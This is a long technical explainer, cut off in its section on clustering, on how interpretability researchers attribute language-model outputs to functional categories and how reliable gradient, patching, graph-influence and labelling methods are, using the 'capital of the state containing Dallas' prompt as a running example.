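# Attributing language-model outputs to functional categories: how the scores are built and how far to trust them

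## What a category score is and what it claims

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained model. Its findings about language models are often claims about categories, such as that an answer came mostly from features for place names, from sentences that set out a plan, or from parts of the network that copy earlier text. A category score is the number used to support such a claim. To calculate one, a researcher scores many small parts of the model or its text by how much each contributed to an output, sorts the parts into labelled groups, and combines the scores within each group.

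Several research groups have studied the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which language models usually complete with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku goes through an intermediate step, Texas, or just reproduces a phrase from its training data. The claim that "Austin" comes mostly from Texas features has no definite meaning until we specify the units, a score for each unit, the labels that make some of them "Texas" units, and a rule for adding up the scores. Changing any of these choices can change which category scores highest.

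### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gives "Austin" a probability of 30.1%. For a question with the same content, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.5% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An explanation of "why Austin" therefore accounts for a weak favourite in Gemma and a near-certainty in Llama.

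A language model computes logits from tokens through a stack of layers. Each token position has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the final "is". The rest of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), uses many neurons to process the information at each position. The model's activations are the values that all these parts take for a given prompt.

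A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label, so many researchers train a second network to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a list of activations h as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues write the reconstruction as ĥ = b + Dz. The columns of D are the directions, called features, z holds the strength of each feature on this input (nearly all zeros), and b is a constant. A transcoder also yields features, but it approximates what a component does instead of reconstructing its activations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda train a wider, mostly inactive layer to approximate what an MLP layer does to its input. Lindsey and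 colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features in total, which can write to their own layer and all later ones.

People assign each feature its name, usually after reading passages of text on which it fires. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, reports that the easiest features to label are input features, which respond to particular tokens, and output features, which promote particular tokens and get names such as "say Austin". The two are easy to confuse. Birardi and Paulo describe a Gemma feature that seems to detect the word "is" when judged on the Dallas prompt alone. On further test prompts, it fires on whichever small word comes just before "capital", so they label it "Say (capital)". Counting it as an "is" feature would credit its whole score to the wrong category.

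An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influence which others and the output. It also contains error nodes, which stand for the part of the model's activity that the features do not reproduce. Even after pruning, the Gemma graph for the Dallas prompt holds 1,182 features, too many to read one by one, so researchers merge features with similar roles into supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand and drew a diagram with boxes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Each box is a functional category, which is a labelled group of units that, according to its author, do the same kind of work.

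Three more tools are common in the literature. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the city in a prompt is in Texas. It doesn't change the model's computation. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or a reference value, and steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. After ablation or steering, researchers check how the output changed.

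### The general form

With these pieces, nearly every category score has the same shape:

S(C) = aggregate of a(i), over all units i in C that pass the cut-off

C is the category, and i is a unit, the smallest thing that gets its own score. The attribution score a(i) is how much unit i contributes to the chosen output under a stated method. The cut-off keeps only the units above a fixed threshold, the k highest, or as many of the highest as it takes to reach some share of the total. The aggregate is the rule for combining the remaining units, usually a sum, a mean or a share.

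As an invented example, suppose the Dallas graph has three Texas features with scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.5. The weakest feature drops out, so S(Texas) is 4.2 as a sum and 2.1 as a mean. If the scores of the surviving features in all categories add up to 10, the Texas share is 42%. Texas may well be the largest category, but it would be false to describe the total as "mostly" Texas, because its share is less than half.

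The pipeline that Arora and colleagues built, for example, scores single MLP neurons, each at one token position. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output, which is how fast the output would rise if the activation rose slightly. The pipeline keeps a neuron only if its score exceeds 0.5% of the target, which is the sum of the five highest logits. An algorithm then sorts the remaining neurons into 64 clusters, by which input tokens drive them and which output tokens they promote, and the aggregate is the mean over a cluster's members. Language models then write the labels from those averages. This is a reasonable way to automate a tedious job, but the labels summarise the scores and so can't independently confirm them.

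The word "mostly" also needs a denominator. In the Gemma graph, Birardi and Paulo place 458 of the 1,182 features (39%) in eight supernodes, which carry about 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output. A human-annotated version groups only 21 features in five supernodes, which carry about 30%. In either version, a category could lead the other labelled categories by a wide margin and still account for a minor part of the total influence.

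The same formula serves quite different kinds of study:

- Studies of word classes take tokens as units. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) sorts the tokens of a model's written reasoning into roles such as symbolic math and "meta-discourse", which covers phrases like "we need to".
- Studies of sentence functions ask whether, for instance, planning sentences matter more than calculating ones. They need a score per sentence, which *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) obtains by averaging the token-to-token scores between each pair of sentences.
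- Studies of attention heads label each head by its job, such as retrieving a passage or recalling a fact; some authors call these cognitive heads.
- Feature studies group SAE or transcoder features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from an interpretability company, starts from the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in the older model GPT-2 Small. It takes the 16 highest-scoring features for each of the ten top logits, picks out the clearest by hand and groups them by apparent function, for example "greater-than" features.

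### Four claims a score may support

Even if the arithmetic is correct and Texas has the highest score, readers commonly interpret that result in four very different ways. Each interpretation needs more evidence than the one before it.

Presence is the weakest claim. It means that units of the category are active when the model produces the output, as when Texas features fire on the Dallas prompt. A record of the activations establishes this if the label is right, and most of the work is in checking the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected passages where the feature fires. Support is stronger if the label predicts when the feature will and won't fire on unseen text, and stronger still if it holds up on passages chosen to make it fail. Ameisen and colleagues find on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, so a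 broad enough category will almost always contain at least one active feature.

Association means that the category's activity varies with the output. For example, Texas features might be strong on prompts that the model completes with "Austin" and weak on those it completes with "Sacramento". Establishing an association takes a set of prompts on which the output varies, preferably including some that the researcher did not use to choose the category. Even an accurate probe shows only association. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network may cause both the activations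 and the refusal.

Their argument rests on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next, and evidence from different rungs can conflict. Arora and colleagues found such a conflict with a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice about pills. Across about 150 variants of the prompt, a cluster labeled "medication safety deflection" had higher scores where harmful answers were rarer (a correlation of −0.57). But when they set the cluster to zero on the base prompt, the rate of harmful answers fell from 28% to 0%, although the label and the correlation suggested it would rise.

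Effect is the claim that changing the units changes the output, and testing it requires changing them. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues set the neurons of a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero. The probability of "Austin" dropped from 96.5% to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Ablating most other clusters alone made little difference, which suggests that damaging just any part of the network would not produce the same drop. A proper test makes this comparison deliberately, using a matched control of equally many units from the same layers but outside the category.

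Many attribution scores, including those built on gradients, estimate what an intervention would do without anyone performing it. These estimates take little compute, but it would be a mistake to report them as measured effects. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs describe a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the MLP neurons, and they treat what they find in a graph as a hypothesis to test in the original model. Even a measured effect holds only for the prompts and the kind of change that the experimenter tried.

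The strongest claim is about mechanism, that the model reaches the output by the function the label names. For the Dallas prompt, that means the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. A drop in the probability of "Austin" can't establish this alone, since many kinds of interference would lower it. The change has to take the form that the proposed mechanism implies. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, and then pushed each group below zero in turn. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" gave completions that were not capitals at all. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model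 answered "Sacramento", which seems unlikely to result from damage alone.

Joshi and colleagues put claims that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour on the counterfactual rung of the causal ladder, and hold that ablation experiments usually reach only the rung below. For a claim about mechanism, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for tests of alternative pathways in addition to a successful intervention. They describe an earlier result by Makelov and others in which an edit to the activations changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the edit. The edit therefore revealed nothing about how the model normally gets its answer. Conversely, removing a feature that a model does use may have no effect, because a second pathway does the same job.

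The Dallas prompt has such an alternative. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku performs the two-step inference, but alongside a shortcut. The swap to Sacramento is good evidence that the Texas step can determine the answer. The word "mostly" refers to how much of "Austin" came through Texas rather than the shortcut in the original run, which the swap does not measure.

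## Scoring single tokens, heads and features

We need a score for each Texas feature before we can say how much of "Austin" came through those features. Researchers have half a dozen formulas for computing it, and one formula can give a feature a high score on the same prompt where another gives it zero.

Every formula that measures contribution requires a choice of output. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the documentation of a software library that scores the tokens of a prompt, offers the probability of the response or its logarithm. The logarithm is the default, and the log-probabilities of the output tokens conveniently add up to that of the whole response. But both choices shrink gradient-based scores when the model is already confident. If p is the probability of the answer and the other logits stay fixed, a small rise in the answer's logit raises p at a rate of p(1 − p) and log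 p at a rate of 1 − p. For "Austin", 1 − p is 0.70 in Gemma (p = 30.1%) and 0.035 in Llama (p = 96.5%), so the same small rise in the logit gives a log-probability score twenty times as high in Gemma. Many studies instead use the logit difference, the answer's logit minus that of a chosen alternative such as "Sacramento". It doesn't level off as the model becomes confident, but the score then covers only what put one city ahead of the other.

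### From activations to gradients

In the formulas below, F is the chosen output, h_i is the activation of unit i on the prompt, and r_i is a reference value, often zero, that stands for the unit's absence.

Pooled activation is the cheapest score:

a(i) = mean (or maximum) of h_i over the token positions

One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) gives this number for every unit. It measures how strongly a unit fired, which is evidence of presence, but it can't measure contribution because F does not appear in the formula. A feature for full stops might fire at 8 and have no effect on "Austin", while a Texas feature fires at 2 and determines the answer. The ranking also depends on the pooling rule. A feature that fires at 6 on only one of twelve tokens has a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 6, while a feature that fires at 1 on all twelve has a mean and a maximum of 1, so the two rules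 rank them in opposite orders.

Activations nevertheless appear in lists of attribution methods. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) explain a language model that classifies patients with Alzheimer's disease. They apply six methods to its last layer and combine the results in a weighted average. One of the six is simply the layer's activations, so part of a unit's score reflects how active it is, whatever its effect on the output. Scores read from a probe have a similar limit, since they measure what a classifier can decode, whether or not the model uses it.

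Gradient times input adds the term that pooled activation lacks:

a(i) = (h_i − r_i) × ∂F/∂h_i, with the gradient taken at the actual run

Computing these scores takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all units at once. Each score estimates how much F would fall if the unit's value changed from h_i to r_i and F's slope stayed constant. A constant slope is a strong assumption because the network contains many nonlinear functions.

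Integrated gradients relaxes it by measuring the slope at several points:

a(i) = (h_i − r_i) × average of ∂F/∂h_i at m points between the reference run and the actual run

This takes m backward passes, but if the units are the inputs and m is large, the scores add up to the whole difference in F between the two runs, a property called completeness. For heads or features inside the model, researchers commonly interpolate the inputs and multiply the average gradient by the unit's total change. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is mathematically incorrect. The correct version, conductance, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation over that step, though the two versions agreed closely in their tests. With either version, scores summed across layers can exceed the total difference in F, because the same influence passes through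 successive layers.

Single-unit ablation uses no gradients at all:

a(i) = F(actual run) − F(run with h_i set to r_i)

Removing one unit while leaving everything else in place measures that unit's actual effect on the model, and it requires one forward pass per unit.

### Two features that can stand in for each other

Suppose two Texas features, x1 and x2, both push towards "Austin", and either alone can bring the output to its maximum. We can write this as F = min(1, x1 + x2). Both features have the value 1 on our prompt, and the reference value is 0.

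The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a slight change in either feature leaves F at 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient times input gives both features a score of 0. Ablating x1 alone leaves F = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same holds for x2, so single ablation also scores both at 0. Adding up either set of scores would give the Texas features a category score of 0, even though removing both takes F from 1 to 0.

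Integrated gradients raises both features together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half, where the cap applies. The average gradient is 0.5, so each feature scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the full change of 1. This result depends on using enough steps. With five steps, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only the first two have a nonzero gradient, so each feature scores 0.4. The scores then add up to 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that the calculation needs more steps. With a single step at the actual run, integrated gradients is identical to gradient times input.

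Saturation and redundancy are separate problems, and ablation solves only the first. Saturation means that small changes to the current values do not affect the output. Redundancy means that another unit compensates when one is removed. If F = min(1, x1) and x1 = 2, the output is saturated but x1 has no backup. Gradient times input gives x1 a score of 0, while ablation correctly finds a drop of 1. If F is the larger of x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, nothing is saturated, but x2 is a backup for x1. Gradient times input gives x1 the full score of 1, but ablating x1 lowers F by only 0.1 because x2 takes over.

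The opposite of redundancy is a pair of units that only work together, as in F = x1 × x2. Both functions go from 0 to 1 when both features come on, but most of the scores trade places:

| Score for x1 and x2 | F = min(1, x1 + x2) | F = x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled activation | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
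| Removing one feature | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Adding one feature to the reference run | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Removing both together | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients divides the total sensibly in both cases, but its scores don't show whether the features substitute for each other or work together. The same is true of Shapley values, which Captum also supports. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a unit over all possible orders of adding the units, and it gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both columns. Calculating it exactly requires the output for every subset of units, or 2ⁿ forward passes for n units, so in practice people estimate the values by sampling.

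### Patching from a second prompt

Activation patching takes its reference values from a matching prompt with a different answer, such as the Dallas prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". One version puts a unit's Oakland activation into the Dallas run and measures how far "Austin" falls. The other puts a unit's Dallas activation into the Oakland run and measures how far "Austin" rises. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes the second version and calls activation patching the gold-standard causal test. As the table shows, the two versions can give opposite results even in a two-unit model, so a study has to report which one it used.

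The choice of second prompt also affects which category can rank first. A unit with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, since the swap changes nothing. The "say a capital" features probably have similar activations on the Dallas and Oakland prompts, so patching would score them near zero. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model no longer named a capital. The same category could therefore rank first under zero ablation and last under patching. Both results would be right, because zero ablation measures what the model needs to produce "Austin", while patching measures what makes the answer "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

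Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the compute needed to patch every component grows in proportion to the number of components, which can make patching them all impractical in large models. In the benchmark that Arora, Acharya and colleagues use, GPT-2 Small has 157 components (heads, MLP blocks and the input) and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,057. Testing all 1,182 features of the Gemma graph one at a time would take 1,182 runs for one prompt.

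Attribution patching replaces those runs with a single backward pass. It is the same calculation as gradient times input, with r_i taken from the second prompt, and it has the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of failure that lead to significant false negatives, units that score near zero even though patching them has an effect. They proposed a variant that fixes both failures and a way to bound the probability that false negatives remain.

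*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a pipeline that scores all heads by attribution patching, computes a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and corrects only those to save compute. The correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for the curve of the output as well as its slope. This seems sensible for gently curved functions. But on a perfectly flat stretch, such as min(1, x1) where x1 is above 1, the slope and curvature are both zero, so no correction calculated there could recover the missing effect.

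### Influence in an attribution graph

An attribution graph has a score for each link as well as for each unit. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, a link's weight is the source feature's activation times the strength of its direct connection to the target, with the attention patterns held at the values they had on the prompt. To get from links to a unit's influence on the output, one takes the absolute values of the weights, scales the links into each node so that they add up to 1, and follows every route:

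a(i) = sum, over all paths from i to the output, of the product of the scaled weights along the path

Suppose "Austin" receives a weight of 3 from "say Austin" and 1 from "Texas", and "say Austin" receives 2 each from "Texas" and "say a capital". After scaling each node's incoming weights to sum to 1, the direct path from "Texas" to "Austin" has a weight of 0.25 and the path through "say Austin" has 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the influence of "Texas" is 0.625. The influence of "say Austin" is 0.75, and that of "say a capital" is 0.375.

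These three numbers add up to 1.75 because influence that passes through two nodes counts at both. We could report that 62.5% of the influence on "Austin" passes through "Texas", or that "Texas" has 36% of all the influence in the graph. Only the first figure supports saying that the influence passes mostly through "Texas". Two other properties of the calculation matter for categories. Because it takes absolute values, a feature that suppresses "Austin" scores as high as one that promotes it equally strongly. It also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the score leaves out whatever made a head attend to "Dallas". Once the transcoder is trained, the calculation takes about one backward pass per node.

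### The same sentence, different word classes

The choice of formula matters more because the formulas' errors are not spread evenly over the categories, as Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. They trained DistilBERT, a small and by now old model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then ran six attribution methods on 9,842 sentence pairs and looked at the four top-scoring tokens in each.

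For three of the methods (gradient times input, and integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input), roughly 10% of the top four tokens were punctuation. The other three methods (the plain gradient, and LIME and Partition SHAP, which remove words and observe the result) gave a profile closer to the words that human annotators had marked as important. Kamp and colleagues put the annotators in a group with these last three methods, then made pairwise comparisons within and across the two groups for stop words, punctuation and parts of speech. Of the 36 comparisons across the groups, 25 showed a significant difference, and none within a group did.

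The pattern is clearest in two-word phrases such as "the ships". Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 such phrases that several methods had selected. The plain gradient ranked the noun in its top four in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, gradient times input selected the determiner, "the". Two researchers studying the same phrases in the same model could therefore credit different words, one nouns and the other function words, because they used different methods. A method's bias also isn't fixed, so one can't simply subtract it. Stop words made up about 40% of the top tokens under integrated gradients in this study, against 10% in an earlier study of question answering.

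Larger units reduce the disagreement. Kamp and colleagues used an agreement measure that runs from 0.5 for complete disagreement to 1, and let the number of selected tokens vary with the sentence. Agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for whole phrases. Random selections would score 0.54 and 0.57 respectively, so the improvement is modest but larger than chance would explain. This suggests that some of the disagreement is about which tokens within a phrase get the credit, which would affect the score of a category such as "determiners" but not one such as "noun phrases".

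Agreement between methods doesn't show which are right, because several methods can share a mistake. Kamp and colleagues still treat it as a rough proxy for accuracy. On that basis they doubt gradient times input and integrated gradients, which often agreed with other methods no better than with a shuffled copy of their own scores.

Mamalakis and colleagues still report high variability between methods in 2026, which they attribute to units that respond to several unrelated things. To reduce it, they switch to SAE features and train a second network to produce a consensus explanation. On their measure of instability, gradient times activation scored about 5.6 for Alzheimer's patients with or without the SAE. The trained consensus on SAE features scored 1.6, but its training objective includes that measure, and a more stable explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

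### Testing the rankings by intervention

*Matryoshka Attribution* has a better test, because it checks each method's ranking against the model's behaviour. It uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification, where the model must work out, for example, which of two people received a drink. Each prompt is paired with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer.

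For each method, Arora, Acharya and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring units as they are, replace all the others with their values from the partner prompt, and measure the logit difference D between the two answers:

faithfulness(k) = (D with k units kept − D with none kept) / (D with all kept − D with none kept)

The main metric, CPR, is the area under this curve as the share of units kept goes from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because a good ranking adds the units that work against the right answer last. The second metric, compactness, measures how often the right answer stays ahead, with much more weight on small sets of units.

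Gradient times input averaged 0.46 on the validation set for heads and MLP blocks. On indirect object identification, it scored 0.25 in GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma, no better than chance. Integrated gradients averaged 0.82 with five steps and 1.30 with ten. In Qwen, it scored 0.25 on the same task with five steps and 1.37 with ten, so the number of steps can determine whether the ranking is better than chance. Rankings from the low-scoring gradient methods differed from the best rankings mainly on MLP blocks and much less on attention heads. This is a problem for category scores because it could shift credit between "recalling facts" and "copying earlier text" if those categories fall largely in different parts of the network.

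Another remedy is to change the rules for passing gradients back through attention and other nonlinear parts, as AttnLRP and GIM do. With one backward pass per example, they averaged 1.32 and 1.31. Expected gradients, which takes a single random point on the path for each example, also averaged 1.31. Using a single point works when we average over hundreds of prompts, but not for one prompt. In our min(1, x1 + x2) example, it would give scores of 0 or 1 and never 0.5.

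Actual patching did worse than I would expect of a gold standard. Putting one counterfactual activation at a time into the original run scored about 1.15 on average over the 12 combinations and took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task. Doing the reverse, restoring one unit at a time in the counterfactual run, scored close to chance. Patching probably did poorly because it tests units one by one, while the benchmark replaces many together. If an answer needs several units at once, restoring any one of them has no effect, as the x1 × x2 column of the table shows.

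The paper's own method, Matryoshka attribution, learns the scores. Every unit starts at zero. At each training step the algorithm draws a random k and gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1:

weight of i = σ(s_i + c_k)

Here s_i is the unit's current score, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and c_k is the constant that makes the weights add up to k. Each activation becomes a mixture of its original and counterfactual values in that proportion. The algorithm then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Since k varies, the smaller sets nest inside the larger ones. With 500 training examples, the algorithm averaged 2.06.

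Arora, Acharya and colleagues also tested smaller units in Llama 3.1 8B. These are the test results for addition, with CPR first and compactness second:

| Units | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.14 / 0.02 | 1.20 / 0.52 | 1.89 / 0.52 |
| MLP neurons | 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.51 | 5.52 / 0.46 |
| SAE features | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 4.02 / 0.36 |

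Gradient times input fails completely on whole components here. On neurons, it matches integrated gradients by CPR but does much worse on compactness, so it is bad at finding the few neurons that matter most. The gap between the methods depends heavily on the task. On four tests of subject–verb agreement, their CPR scores for heads and MLP blocks were within 0.04 of each other, so validating gradient times input on grammar would not reveal its failure on arithmetic.

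The learned scores' lead should count for less, because their training objective closely resembles the CPR test. On SAE features, integrated gradients had higher compactness than the standard version of Matryoshka in all eight tasks. A version of Matryoshka trained more often on small k beat integrated gradients on compactness in five tasks and tied in one, but its CPR was lower than the standard version's in all eight. The ranking of the other methods also depends on the intervention. AttnLRP did much better than expected gradients when the replaced units were set to zero instead of their counterfactual values.

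### Scores to add up

To score a category, we need unit scores that can be meaningfully added, and scores can rank units well without meeting this requirement. Adding the same constant to every Matryoshka score changes nothing in the method, but it can change which category has the higher total. Suppose category A has one unit with a score of 3, and category B has two units with scores of −1 and −2. A leads by 3 to −3, but if we add 10 to every score, B leads by 17 to 13. The sum of these scores is therefore meaningless, though we can use them to count how many of a category's units are in the top 100 over a whole set of prompts.

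Integrated gradients is the best default for sums, because it divides up a definite total, at least within one set of inputs. Gradient times input is defensible when there are too many neurons or features for slower methods, provided that real ablations of a sample of units give similar numbers. Unlike purely observational scores, it at least depends on the output. Single ablation and patching suit a few hundred heads and are the right choice for a claim about one named unit. Graph influence is useful for a category in the middle of a chain, such as Texas, if the denominator is explicit. I would use pooled activation only to find candidate units and check their labels.

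The category profile is worth computing a second time with a method that fails differently. Gradient times input and single ablation are a poor pair because both start from the actual run and consider one unit at a time. In the two-feature table they give identical answers in both columns, including the wrong zero. Attribution patching and gradient times input are the same formula, so their agreement is no evidence. Integrated gradients and single ablation are a better pair because their disagreement is informative. For min(1, x1 + x2), the integrated gradients add up to 1 and the ablation effects to 0, a sign that either unit can substitute for the other. For x1 × x2, the sums are 1 and 2, a sign that each unit has an effect only when the other is present. If the two methods rank different categories first, removing all of a category's units at once, for each category in turn, shows which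 ranking to believe.

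## Sorting tokens and features into categories

Before we can remove all of a category's units, we have to know which units belong to it. In the calculations so far, we accepted three features as "Texas" features because someone had labeled them that way. But in the Dallas graph, an automated pipeline put over twenty times as many features into categories as a human annotator did, so the labels may matter as much as the scoring formula.

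Researchers get labels mainly by writing rules, running a clustering algorithm, asking a language model, or having people apply a fixed list of categories. These methods differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce, and some mistakes distort a category score far more than others.

### Written rules

The rule for sorting tokens can be as simple as a word list. Birardi and Paulo use a list of 87 English function words, such as "is", "the" and "of", to separate them from content words. Anyone can check such a list, but it ignores context, so "will" counts as a function word even in a sentence about somebody's last will. It also doesn't work for other languages. On the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), the English list gave incoherent results because it lacked words like "de" and "est". Adding a short French list and a longer list of tokens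 to ignore fixed the problem.

Features are harder to categorize than tokens because no dictionary lists what they mean. Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, infers a feature's role from the tokens it fires on across several related prompts. In batch runs, it starts with the features that together carry 95% of the influence in the attribution graph, usually 200 to 700 features. A separate language model then picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts that vary the concepts but keep roughly the same sentence structure. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline runs the model being studied on each prompt and records how strongly each feature fires on each token.

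It condenses the results into an activation signature, a short list of numbers for each feature. The rules use these:

- Peak consistency is the share of probe prompts on which the feature fires most strongly on its usual token.
- Distinct peaks is the number of different tokens on which it fires most strongly.
- func_vs_sem_pct compares the feature's highest activation on a function word, F, with its highest on a content word, S. It equals 100 × (F − S) / (the larger of the two), so it is 50 if F is twice S.
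- conf_F is the classifier's confidence that the feature peaks on function words. Birardi and Paulo give no formula for it.
- conf_S is 1 minus the share of prompts on which the feature peaks on a function word.
- Sparsity is the median of (peak − mean) / peak over the prompts. A feature that fires on only one of twelve tokens has a sparsity of 0.92, and one that fires equally on all twelve has a sparsity of 0.

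The pipeline tries the rules in this order and stops at the first match:

| Order | Role | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semantic-Dictionary | peak consistency ≥ 0.80 and at most one distinct peak |
| 2 | Say-X | func_vs_sem_pct ≥ 50, conf_F ≥ 0.90 and layer ≥ 7 |
| 3 | Relationship | sparsity < 0.45 |
| 4 | Semantic-Concept | layer ≤ 3, or conf_S ≥ 0.50, or func_vs_sem_pct < 50 |
| 5 | Review | everything else |

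A Semantic-Dictionary feature detects one token, such as a layer 0 feature that fires on "iPhone" and almost nothing else. Say-X features promote an upcoming word, so they peak on the small words before it. A Relationship feature fires across the prompt, like one in layer 7 that responds to nearly every word of "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is". Semantic-Concept features respond to several related content words, such as "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting". The pipeline drops Review features from the analysis.

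Next, the pipeline names each feature. It names a semantic feature after the token on which the feature fires most strongly. For a Say-X feature, it uses the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forwards from "is" or "the" and backwards from "of". It then groups features with the same role and name into one category, provided that their role and name hold on at least 60% of the probe prompts.

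Naming features after single tokens can split a category in two. In the graph for Huckleberry Finn, 64 features belong to a category called "Finn" and 65 to one called "uckleberry", because the model splits the name into separate tokens. Either category could rank below another category that the two combined would outrank.

The thresholds can also change a ranking. A hypothetical feature in layer 12 has a func_vs_sem_pct of 55, a peak consistency of 0.6, a sparsity of 0.5 and a conf_S of 0.11. It fails the first rule because its peak consistency is below 0.80. If its conf_F is 0.90, it meets all three conditions for Say-X. If its conf_F is 0.89, it fails that rule and the next two, because its sparsity is too high for Relationship and it meets none of the three alternatives for Semantic-Concept. It then falls into Review and is dropped from the analysis. If this feature has an attribution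 score of 2.0, the other "say Austin" features total 3.0 and the Texas features total 4.2, then "say Austin" leads Texas by 5.0 to 4.2 with the feature and trails by 3.0 to 4.2 without it.

Features in Review don't come evenly from all the roles. A feature falls outside the Semantic-Concept rule only if it is above layer 3, peaks mostly on function words, and has a func_vs_sem_pct of at least 50. Such a feature is nearly a Say-X feature, and misses that role only because its conf_F is too low or it is in layers 4 to 6. Excluding Review features can therefore lower the Say-X total but hardly affects the semantic ones. The layer condition is also a little odd. Birardi and Paulo describe Say-X features as belonging to the later half of the network, but the rule allows them from layer 7, only about a quarter of the way up Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Since the rule excludes earlier layers, its labels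 can't be evidence that Say-X features don't occur there.

It isn't entirely clear how many labels depend on the exact thresholds. Birardi and Paulo write in their limitations section that they did not measure threshold sensitivity, but an appendix to the same paper reports that moving any one of the four main thresholds by 10% changed between 0.05% and 1.5% of the labels on about 8,000 features. These statements don't fit together well, though the small changes suggest that the labels as a whole are stable. They are weaker evidence that category scores are stable, because the test counted every feature equally, and a category score may depend on a few features with high scores. In the invented example, changing one label was enough to alter the category scores.

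Birardi and Paulo also checked whether a feature that appears in two related graphs gets the same label in both. For prompts about state capitals, 76.6% of shared features kept their category and 7.3% moved to an unrelated one. For prompts about book authors, 39.7% moved to an unrelated one, which Birardi and Paulo attribute to difficulty matching literary names. The remaining features changed in ways they consider appropriate. For example, 15 features moved from "say Austin" in the Dallas graph to "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph.

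Counting those 15 features under "say Austin" may not be appropriate. A feature that fires before "Austin" in one set of prompts and before "Sacramento" in another probably promotes state capitals in general. The Dallas probe prompts couldn't show this because Austin is the only capital they name. Putting these features under "say Austin" would overstate how much of the computation is specific to Austin and understate the role of "say a capital". Adding a few probe prompts with other capitals would help. Birardi and Paulo suggest near-miss prompts, which differ from the original in one concept that the model might confuse.

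### Clustering

A clustering algorithm needs no list of roles. ADAG, the pipeline from Arora and colleagues, compares neurons by two attribution profiles, which it calculates for each neuron on each prompt:

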